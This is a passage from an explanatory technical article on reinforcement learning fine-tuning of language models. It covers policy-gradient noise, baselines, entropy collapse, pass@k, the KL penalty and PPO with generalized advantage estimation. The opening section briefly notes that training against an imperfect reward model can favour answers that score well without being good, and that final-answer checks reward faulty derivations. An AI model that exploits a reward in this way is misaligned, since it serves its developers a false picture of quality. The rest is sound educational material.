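# Gradient variance and entropy collapse in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

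## How reinforcement learning fine-tunes a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until it draws a special token that ends the answer. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Further training, called post-training, teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, which is one part of post-training, the model learns from answers it has generated itself. Each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

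In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This suits qualities such as clarity or tact, but the reward model only approximates human judgement, and long training against it can favour answers that score well without being good. A verifiable reward replaces the reward model with a program that compares the final number in a maths answer with the known solution, or runs generated code on test cases, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

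*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open post-training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert recalls that the team first planned to call the rewards "ground truth", but chose "verifiable" because a coding task can have many correct programs, and a test can recognise them all without a reference answer. He credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models successfully trained this way. In maths, the check usually covers only the final answer, so a faulty derivation that reaches the right answer still receives the full reward.

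### One training step

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, each token is an action, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text so far. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning.

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the policy generates one or more complete answers, called rollouts. For example, *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 maths problems per step and eight rollouts per problem, for a total of 256 rollouts. In its runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, each rollout is up to 3,000 tokens long. The verifier gives each rollout a reward. An optimiser then slightly adjusts the network's weights to make the tokens of correct rollouts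 more probable in the contexts where they occurred and, in most algorithms, the tokens of incorrect rollouts less probable. The next step samples from the adjusted policy.

Training usually goes through the same problems many times. In its trial runs on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, *Tulu 3* went through the 7,473 training problems about 13 times.

No one shows the model a correct solution during this loop, so if all eight rollouts for a problem fail, there is no successful answer to reinforce. Many developers therefore test the starting model before training and keep only problems of medium difficulty, which Lambert puts at a success rate of 20 to 80%.

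### The policy gradient

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer, $r(x,y)$ for the reward and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$. Training tries to maximise the average reward over all training prompts and all the answers the policy might give to them,

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \; \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

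where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts. The inner sum is the expected reward on one prompt, also written $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$. With rewards of 1 and 0, $J$ is simply the probability that a single rollout on a random training prompt is correct.

To increase $J$ the optimiser needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises $J$ fastest. The verifier is an ordinary program, so there is nothing to differentiate there. The weights affect $J$ only by changing how often each answer comes up. For one prompt, the expectation is a sum over all possible answers, and so is its gradient:

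$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can evaluate this sum, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Sampling can estimate it, but only once it has the form of an average over the policy's own answers. The log-derivative identity puts it in that form. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, and therefore $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting this gives

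$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the score of the answer: the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more likely. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum and its score is the sum of the token scores. Averaging over $N$ sampled rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_N$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$ then gives the estimator

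$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

This method, which multiplies the reward by the score, is called REINFORCE. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced it for small networks with random units. The last two letters of the acronym stand for "characteristic eligibility", Williams's term for the score.

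The network outputs a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. At a single position, the score is the derivative of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the logits. It equals one minus the token's probability for the sampled token, and minus the token's probability for each of the others. With four equally likely tokens, the score is +0.75 for the sampled token and −0.25 for each alternative. If the sampled token already had probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the score is +0.03 for the sampled token and −0.01 for each alternative. Rewarding a token therefore pushes its logit up and every other logit down, but only slightly if the token was already nearly certain.

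The estimator multiplies every token's term in a rollout by the same reward, however much the token contributed to the answer. With rewards of 1 for correct rollouts and 0 for incorrect ones, incorrect rollouts contribute nothing to the estimate. They push probabilities down only if the algorithm subtracts a baseline, some typical reward, so that a failure counts as negative. The main reason to subtract a baseline, however, is to reduce the noise in $\hat g$. The derivation also assumes that rollouts are on-policy, meaning sampled from the current policy. Algorithms that reuse rollouts from an older version of the policy correct for the difference with an importance ratio.

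### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. At position $t$ of an answer, the token entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

with the sum running over all tokens $a$ in the vocabulary. Take a next-token distribution of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). The first token contributes 0.030 and the other three 0.046 each, for a total of 0.168. A uniform distribution over four tokens has entropy $\ln 4$, or 1.386. For sampling the difference is large. Suppose eight rollouts all pass through this point with the same text before it. Under the peaked distribution all eight take the same token 78% of the time, and under the uniform one this happens about once in 16,000 trials.

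Policy entropy is the average token entropy over the policy's own rollouts. Papers compute this average differently. Xu and colleagues average within each answer and then across answers, whereas *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) pools the tokens of the sampled answers, which gives long answers more weight. For one answer of 100 tokens with average entropy 1.0 and another of 900 tokens with average entropy 0.1, the first method gives 0.55 and the second gives 0.19. This makes absolute values hard to compare across papers, and a fall within one training run is more informative.

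Entropy also varies greatly from token to token around this average. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured the entropy of a million tokens of generated reasoning and found that 80% had entropy of at most 0.672, slightly below that of an even choice between two tokens (0.693). The preceding text nearly determines most tokens. The paper calls the high-entropy minority "forking tokens" because different choices there often lead to different lines of reasoning.

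During RLVR, policy entropy often drops to near zero early in training, which researchers call entropy collapse. In the 7-billion-parameter runs of Xu and colleagues, entropy started at about 0.25 and fell sharply within the first 50 steps. The objective $J$ does not penalize this drop, because a policy that always gives the same correct solution has an expected reward of 1, the same as a policy that gives ten different correct solutions equally often.

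Policy entropy is an imperfect measure of diversity. *PrAg-PO* (2026) points out that token entropy is local, while diversity is a property of whole answers, and that the entropy of whole answers can't be computed exactly for a language model. Sampling can estimate it, because the token entropies along a rollout add up, on average, to the entropy of the whole answer. The harder problem is that two answers can use the same method even if every sentence differs. For example, a model that splits its probability between "so" and "therefore" has positive entropy even if it only ever uses one method.

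### Counting solved problems with pass@k

A more direct way to ask what a model can do is to let it try several times. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled answers solves. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, and supplied the estimator that is now standard. One draws $n \ge k$ answers per problem, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

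$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over the problems. The fraction is the share of all $k$-answer subsets that contain no correct answer. With $n = 10$, $c = 2$ and $k = 5$ there are 252 subsets, 56 of which miss both correct answers, so the estimate is $1 - 56/252 = 0.78$.

Computing $1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$ from the observed success rate of 0.2 gives a biased estimate. Chen and colleagues show that it is too low on average because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$, so errors in the estimated success rate do not cancel.

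Codex solved 28.8% of the test problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The best sampling temperature also depended on $k$. For a 679-million-parameter version of the model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature flattens the next-token distribution, which makes answers more varied. This somewhat lowers accuracy on a single try but raises the chance that at least one of many samples is correct.

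Two models can therefore have the same pass@1 but different pass@k. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never solves the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first model's pass@10 is 99.9%, while the second's is still 50%. For this reason, researchers use pass@k at large $k$ to estimate a model's coverage, the set of problems it can solve within a stated, large number of attempts.

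### The optional KL penalty

Many algorithms add a term that holds the policy near a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of the reinforcement learning. The term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given prompt is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,].$$

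The divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two agree and grows large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. Training maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The best possible policy under the penalised objective has a simple form, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

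with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.5$, each correct answer gains a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ over each incorrect one, so a reference model that is right 10% of the time becomes a policy that is right 45% of the time. The proportions among the correct answers stay as they were in the reference model. In theory, then, the penalty protects variety among correct solutions, which plain expected reward does not, although a real training run need not come near this optimum. By the same formula, an answer that the reference model practically never gives can stay out of reach unless $\beta$ is small.

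*Tulu 3* kept the penalty. Lowering $\beta$ let the model drift further from its starting point, and its average score over a broad set of benchmarks typically fell. Developers of later reasoning models often removed the penalty, as in Magistral and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Lambert's explanation is that their runs were longer, automatic checks are harder to exploit than a reward model, and a policy can explore further from its starting point without the penalty.

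Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning fine-tuning explores, since every update starts from answers the policy has already sampled. Does this training find solutions the base model could not reach, or does it only sharpen the model by raising the probability of answers it already gives? What causes the noise in the gradient and the narrowing of the policy, and how much can a better algorithm reduce them?

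## Why a single pass-or-fail reward gives a noisy gradient

The estimator $\hat g$ equals the true gradient on average, but the estimate from any one batch can point far away from it. Its variance measures how far. Since $\hat g$ is a vector with one entry per weight, the usual definition is the expected squared distance from the true gradient:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat g] = \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - \nabla J\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 - \|\nabla J\|^2.$$

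This noise slows training down. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, start from a standard bound on the expected gain from one step of size $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_{t+1})] - J(\theta_t) \;\ge\; \alpha \|\nabla J\|^2 - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\left(\|\nabla J\|^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\hat g]\right),$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move. The first term grows with $\alpha$ and the second with $\alpha^2$, so a noisy gradient calls for small steps. The bound is largest at $\alpha = \frac{1}{L}\,\|\nabla J\|^2 / (\|\nabla J\|^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\hat g])$. If the variance is 50 times the squared gradient, the best step is 1/51 of the step one could take without noise. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this ratio into a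 rule that adjusts the learning rate during training.

### Prompts, rollouts and tokens

A batch with $n$ prompts and $m$ rollouts per prompt is random in two ways, because chance picks both the prompts and the rollouts. Write $\nabla J_x$ for the exact gradient on prompt $x$ and $V_x$ for the variance of a single rollout's contribution on that prompt. The two sources then add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat g] = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}_x[\nabla J_x] + \frac{1}{nm}\,\mathbb{E}_x[V_x].$$

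Huang and colleagues derive an equivalent formula. More rollouts per prompt shrink only the second term. Even with unlimited rollouts on 32 problems, the first term would remain, because different problems call for different changes to the model. For a fixed total of $nm$ rollouts, variance under the formula is lowest with one rollout on each of many prompts. The main statistical reason to draw several rollouts per prompt is to estimate how hard the prompt is, which is needed to set a baseline.

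The length of the answer matters too. The score $S$ of an answer is the sum of its token scores $s_t$, and each token score averages to zero given the text before it. Products of token scores from different positions therefore also average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|S\|^2 = \mathbb{E} \sum_t \|s_t\|^2.$$

So the squared size of the score grows with every token, and one reward multiplies all of it.

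Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and only one of them affects whether it passes. The other 999 contribute nothing to the true gradient, because their scores average to zero whatever the reward is. But in any single rollout, the reward multiplies their scores as well as the decisive token's, which adds noise to the estimate. If all the token scores are of similar size, the variance is about 1,000 times what it would be if the reward multiplied only the decisive token's score, so reaching the same noise level takes about 1,000 times as many rollouts.

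Real answers are less extreme than this because most tokens are nearly certain, which makes their scores small. The expected squared size of a token's score with respect to the logits is $1 - \sum_a \pi(a)^2$, which is 0.75 for four equally likely tokens and 0.059 for the peaked distribution (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Most of the noise therefore comes from the minority of high-entropy tokens, called forking tokens. But a long answer has many of these, and a single pass-or-fail reward doesn't show which of them mattered. PPO trains a critic to estimate this.

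### Subtracting a baseline

A baseline $b$ replaces the reward $r$ by the advantage $r - b$. This leaves the average of the estimator unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

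The probabilities always sum to one, so pushing all answers up by the same amount has no effect on average. The first step takes $b$ out of the sum, which is valid only if $b$ is the same for every $y$. $b$ may depend on the prompt, the weights and the rewards of *other* rollouts for the prompt. An average that includes the rollout's own reward violates this condition.

Which $b$ gives the least noise? For a fixed prompt, a single rollout contributes $(r-b)S$, with variance

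$$V(b) = \mathbb{E}\,[(r-b)^2 \|S\|^2] - \|\nabla J_x\|^2.$$

The last term does not depend on $b$. Setting the derivative of the first to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[(r-b)\|S\|^2] = 0$, and therefore

$$b^\star = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,r\,\|S\|^2\,]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,\|S\|^2\,]}.$$

This is a weighted average of the reward, in which answers with large scores count for more because they add more noise. The plain average, which for pass-or-fail rewards is the success rate $p$ on the prompt, is a different number in general. Chung and colleagues give the difference as

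$$b^\star - p = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, \|S\|^2)}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,\|S\|^2\,]}.$$

So the expected reward $p$ is the best baseline exactly when correct and incorrect answers have the same average squared score norm. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call the expected reward the variance-minimising choice without stating this condition. If incorrect answers have twice the average squared norm of correct ones, then at $p = 0.5$ the best baseline is 1/3.

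Most algorithms use some estimate of $p$ anyway, because a separate gradient norm for every rollout takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues did compute the norms, in training runs of up to 285 steps with Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on maths problems. Their baseline also includes the KL penalty. They report that the ratio of noise to squared gradient, averaged over training, was 13,400 with the norm-weighted baseline, 16,700 with a plain average over the other rollouts and 14,300 with GRPO. If this is the noise of a single rollout, as the paper defines it, a batch of 256 independent rollouts would still have about 50 times as much noise as signal, even with the best baseline.

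The reduction is real but modest, and each figure comes from a separate training run, so the policies differ as well as the baselines. The accuracy gains are even smaller. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the norm-weighted baseline scored 55.0% and GRPO scored 52.5%. All the scores on that test are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests that it has 40 problems and that the norm-weighted baseline solved one more than GRPO.

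### The case of equal score norms

If correct and incorrect answers have the same average squared norm, $s^2$, the norm factors out, and the part of the variance that depends on the reward is $\mathbb{E}[(r-b)^2]$. Without a baseline, this equals $\mathbb{E}[r^2] = p$. With $b = p$, it equals the variance of the reward, $p(1-p)$, which is a reduction by a fraction $p$.

The signal changes with $p$ too. Let $\Delta$ be the average score of correct answers minus the average score of incorrect ones. Because scores average to zero over all answers, the gradient works out as

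$$\nabla J_x = \mathbb{E}[(r-p)\,S] = p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

Dividing the squared gradient by the noise gives the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one rollout:

$$\frac{p^2(1-p)^2\,\|\Delta\|^2}{p(1-p)\,s^2} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{s^2}.$$

Averaging over $m$ rollouts multiplies this by $m$, so if $\Delta$ and $s$ stay the same, the number of rollouts needed for a given ratio is proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$.

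| Success rate $p$ | Factor without baseline | Factor with $b = p$ | Saving | Rollouts needed, relative to $p = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.1% | 250 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 5% | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 95% | 5.3 |

The baseline helps least where success is rare. At $p = 0.95$ it removes nearly all the noise from the many successes that carry little information, but at $p = 0.05$ it has little to remove, since 19 of 20 rollouts already contribute zero without it. The noise there comes from whichever rare success turns up, and no baseline makes successes more frequent. With $p = 0.001$ and eight rollouts, the chance of seeing any success is 0.8%. Keeping only problems with success rates of 20 to 80%, as Lambert describes, keeps the values in the last column below 1.6.

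In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) faced the rare-success case in this table. They trained models to recover from errors planted in their own partial solutions, which the models at first almost never did. Larger groups of rollouts would have made a success in the batch more likely, but would have required much more compute. They instead raised $p$ by having the model write repairs when given both the clean and the corrupted passage, then training it to imitate those repairs when given only the corrupted one.

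### When the usual baseline makes things worse

The assumption of equal norms can fail badly. Take a policy with a single weight $\theta$ and only two possible answers, where the correct one has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The score is $1-p$ for the correct answer and $-p$ for the incorrect one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the correct answer contributes $(1-b)(1-p)$ to the gradient estimate and the incorrect one contributes $bp$, so the variance is

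$$p(1-p)\,(1-p-b)^2.$$

At $p = 0.95$, the true gradient is 0.0475. Without a baseline, a correct answer contributes 0.05 and an incorrect one contributes 0, so the variance is about 0.0001. With the baseline $b = p$, a correct answer contributes 0.0025 and an incorrect one contributes 0.9025. The average is still 0.0475, but almost all of it comes from incorrect answers, which are only 5% of samples, and the variance is 0.0385, more than 300 times as high. The best baseline is $b = 1-p = 0.05$. Both answers then contribute exactly 0.0475, and the variance is zero.

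This follows from the formula for $b^\star$. The incorrect answer's squared score is 361 times that of the correct one, so the weighted average of the reward is close to the incorrect answer's reward of 0. Such an extreme ratio is unlikely in a language model, because its scores are sums over many tokens and many different texts count as correct. Incorrect answers that are much longer than correct ones would also pull $b^\star$ toward 0, but less strongly.

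### Shrinkage baselines

In practice nobody knows $p$. The usual estimate is the leave-one-out mean, the average reward of the other $m-1$ rollouts for the same prompt, and with few rollouts it is itself noisy. As long as $b$ is independent of the rollout's own reward,

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-b)^2] = p(1-p) + \mathbb{E}[(b-p)^2],$$

so any error in the baseline adds directly to the gradient noise. For the leave-one-out mean the extra term is $p(1-p)/(m-1)$. It doubles the reward-dependent factor with two rollouts per prompt and raises it by a third with four.

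Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, reduce this error by borrowing information from the other prompts in the batch. They take the idea from Stein's paradox, a result from the 1950s: to estimate three or more averages at once from normally distributed data, one can lower the total squared error by pulling each estimate towards a common value. Pass-or-fail rewards are not normally distributed, so Zeng and colleagues derive their own formula. For rollout $j$ of prompt $i$ the baseline is

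$$b_{ij} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat\mu_i^{-j} + \lambda\,\hat\mu_{-i}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{v+s}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_i^{-j}$ is the leave-one-out mean and $\hat\mu_{-i}$ is the average reward over all other prompts. The quantity $v$ is the average sampling variance of the leave-one-out means, and $s$ is the variance of the true success rates across prompts. In training, the algorithm estimates $v$ and $s$ from the other prompts only. The baseline may be systematically too high or too low for a given prompt, but it never depends on the rollout's own answer, so the gradient stays unbiased.

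For example, a batch might have 64 prompts with four rollouts each, where half the prompts have a success rate of 0.3 and half 0.7. Then $v = 0.21/3 = 0.07$ and $s = 0.04$, which gives $\lambda = 0.63$. If the three other rollouts for a prompt all succeed, the leave-one-out mean is 1 and the shrinkage baseline is 0.69. Across the batch, shrinkage reduces the squared error of the baseline from 0.07 to about 0.026, which lowers the reward-dependent factor by 16%, from 0.28 to about 0.236. With more rollouts per prompt, or success rates that vary more across prompts, $\lambda$ falls and the shrinkage baseline approaches the leave-one-out mean.

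Zeng and colleagues report that their baseline improved pass@1 relative to the leave-one-out mean by 2.3 to 5.5% on maths tests, for two models trained with four rollouts per problem, and by 4.8 to 15.2% on logic puzzles. They also report a smaller comparison that covers more baselines and averages over five random seeds. There, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K for 500 steps reached 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9% with two, four and eight rollouts. The margin over the best competing baseline was between 0.4 and 0.9 points in each case.

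The measured gradient variance fell by 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% in four training runs. A better estimate of $p$ probably doesn't account for the largest drop. Under equal score norms, even exact knowledge of $p$ would cut the variance by at most half with two rollouts and at most a quarter with four. Separate runs also train different policies, which can differ in gradient noise for other reasons. The same paper reports a cleaner check on saved checkpoints, where the policy is fixed. Judged against reference values from extensive sampling, the shrinkage baseline was closer to the true success rates and gave gradients closer to the true one.

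### Baselines and commitment

Chung and colleagues argue that variance alone is an incomplete measure of how good a baseline is, because the current policy generates the next batch of data. An unlucky sample that pushes the weights in a wrong direction also changes what the policy samples afterwards.

They separate the two effects by comparing baselines that give the same variance. The variance is a quadratic function of $b$ with its minimum at $b^\star$, so it is the same for $b^\star + \epsilon$ and $b^\star - \epsilon$. They tested such pairs on a bandit problem in which the policy picks one of three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy gave the best action a probability of 0.6%. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, all 15 runs with the higher baseline ended at the best action, while some runs with the lower baseline, and some with $b^\star$ itself, quickly settled on the second-best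 action and stayed there.

The sign of the advantage explains the difference. With a low baseline, $r - b$ is positive for almost any action, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it samples. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most sampled actions less likely, so the policy keeps trying alternatives. Chung and colleagues also prove that for some three-action problems, the minimum-variance baseline leads to a suboptimal policy with positive probability, while a baseline with higher variance reaches the best policy with certainty.

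These results use the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides the update for a sampled action by that action's probability. Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, a later paper that shares two authors with the first, work out how fast is too fast. Imagine that by bad luck the policy samples the same inferior action at every step, and ask how quickly the total probability of all the other actions shrinks. If it is $1/(t+1)^2$ at step $t$, the chance of never sampling another action is

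$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right) = \frac{1}{2},$$

so the bad luck can last forever. If it is $1/(t+1)$, the corresponding product over $T$ steps is $1/(T+1)$, which goes to zero, and sooner or later the policy tries something else. The boundary lies at a rate of $1/t$.

Without a baseline and with positive rewards, each natural gradient update adds at least a fixed amount to the sampled action's logit, so if the same action keeps being sampled, the other probabilities shrink exponentially. With the expected reward as baseline, the repeated action's advantage goes to zero as its probability approaches one, and the other probabilities shrink only like $1/t$. Mei and colleagues prove that with this baseline the policy converges to the best action with probability one. The variance of the natural gradient is unbounded in both cases, so bounded variance can't explain the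 difference.

Their guarantee gives little information about speed. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the policy started with 88% of its probability on an action worth 0.95 and took about 8 million updates to switch to an action worth 0.97. PPO and GRPO also follow the ordinary gradient, whose variance stays bounded in these small problems. Chung and colleagues prove that, in a two-action problem, following this gradient eventually leads the policy to the best action, but in their experiments a low baseline could still keep the policy near the wrong action for a long time.

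For pass-or-fail rewards, any baseline strictly between 0 and 1 gives correct answers a positive advantage and incorrect ones a negative advantage, so training with $b = p$ does not reinforce wrong answers. Training can still narrow the choice among correct answers. Suppose a policy always answers correctly, giving one solution with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$. The expected reward is 1 for every $q$, so the true gradient is zero. Without a baseline, each sampled solution receives a reward of 1 and becomes more likely, so $q$ wanders at random. Once $q$ gets close to 0 or 1, it stays there for a long time, because the policy rarely samples the other solution and the gradient of the common one's log-probability is tiny. Noise alone has then removed most of the policy's entropy. With $b = p = 1$, every update is zero and $q$ does not move. At lower success rates, each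 sampled correct answer keeps an advantage of $1-p$, so the baseline slows the drift without stopping it.

Chung and colleagues saw the link to entropy in a multi-step task, a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Policy entropy fell faster with lower baselines, and with the lowest baseline the policy stopped reaching any goal. Higher baselines kept more entropy and earned more reward, though the policy did not fully converge to the best route.

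The evidence is weaker for language models. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to the average reward of a small group of rollouts, which is below the true success rate about half the time. If $p = 0.5$ and only two of eight rollouts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The error goes the other way in the other half of the groups, so the argument depends on overestimates doing more harm than underestimates. Garg and colleagues never let the baseline fall below a fixed threshold for correctness. They report that models trained this way on code did better on maths than those trained with GRPO, and that models trained on maths did better on code. But they used graded rewards, so a wrong answer can beat a poor group average and receive a positive advantage. Their threshold also prevents this, so slower commitment may not explain any of the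 improvement.

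## PPO: a learned critic and clipped updates

The baselines in the previous section are single numbers for a whole answer, so every token in the answer gets the same advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a baseline that changes from token to token. It also takes several optimiser steps on each batch of rollouts, with a clipped objective meant to keep those steps from moving the policy too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

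PPO came into use for language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert recounts that ChatGPT was widely known to have been trained with a variant of PPO, and that many early projects built on that. RLHF with PPO needs four networks: the policy, the reward model, a frozen reference model for the KL penalty, and the critic. RLVR needs no reward model and often no reference model, so the critic is the main overhead.

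### What the critic learns

The critic is usually a second language model about as large as the policy, but it outputs a single number instead of a next-token distribution. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested PPO with a critic that started as a copy of the policy, and trained all of the critic's weights.

The critic takes the prompt and the first $t-1$ tokens of an answer and outputs a number $V_t$. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared error $(V_t - r)^2$ at every position, where $r$ is the reward the finished answer received. If 60% of the continuations from some point pass the check, the expected error is $0.6(1-V)^2 + 0.4V^2$, which is lowest at $V = 0.6$. A well-trained critic therefore estimates, at each token, the probability that the answer will be correct.

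Since $V_t$ depends only on the text before token $t$, subtracting it from the reward leaves the gradient unbiased.

### Generalized advantage estimation

A critic can do more than supply a baseline. The difference

$$\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$$

is the change in predicted success after token $t$, and at the last token the actual reward $r$ takes the place of $V_{t+1}$. If the critic is right, $\delta_t$ is an unbiased estimate of how much better that token was than the policy's average choice there.

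One can also look further ahead. Adding up $k$ successive differences gives $V_{t+k} - V_t$, because everything in between cancels, and adding them up to the end of the answer gives $r - V_t$. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, take a weighted average of all these estimates, in which the $k$-step estimate has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. Every estimate with $k > l$ contains $\delta_{t+l}$, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$, so the average is

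$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

This equals $\delta_t$ at $\lambda = 0$ and $r - V_t$ at $\lambda = 1$. The original formula also contains a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks later rewards. Here $\gamma = 1$, as in the PPO runs of Choi and colleagues.

The earlier example of a 1,000-token answer in which only one token matters, say token 600, shows the trade-off. A good choice there always leads to a pass and a bad one to a fail, and each happens half the time. A perfect critic outputs 0.5 up to that point and 1 or 0 afterwards, so $\delta_{600}$ is $\pm 0.5$ and every other difference is zero. Tokens after 600 get an advantage of zero. A token $j$ places before it gets $\lambda^j$ times $\pm 0.5$, which is pure noise.

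If the critic has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 at every token, the only non-zero difference is at the last token. The decisive token comes 400 tokens earlier, so it receives only $\lambda^{400}$ times the advantage it should.

| $\lambda$ | Perfect critic: noise, relative to the decisive token's alone | Useless critic: share of the advantage that reaches the decisive token |
| --- | --- | --- |
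| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.000000001 |
| 0.999 | 350 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 600 | 1 |

The noise column shows the sum of the squared advantages, assuming token scores are similar in size. With a single baseline of 0.5 for the whole answer, this sum would be 1,000.

A low $\lambda$ thus removes nearly all the noise if the critic is good, but if the critic is bad, it removes nearly all the signal, a bias that more rollouts do not average out. Schulman and colleagues (2015) call bias more pernicious than variance because it can lead the algorithm to a poor solution even with unlimited data. Choi and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$, following earlier work on Open-Reasoner-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. At that setting, a bad critic can add noise but no bias, and even a perfect critic removes noise only from tokens that come after the outcome is settled.

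### Reusing rollouts

Generating an answer of several thousand tokens is slow, so using it for only one small step is wasteful. PPO splits a batch of answers into smaller parts, takes a step on each, and may go through the whole batch several times. Doing this with the plain policy gradient often led to "destructively large policy updates" in the experiments of Schulman and colleagues.

After the first step, the rollouts come from a policy that no longer exists, so they are off-policy. An average over the old policy's choices can still estimate an average over the new policy's, if each choice gets the right weight. For any function $f$ of the sampled token $a$,

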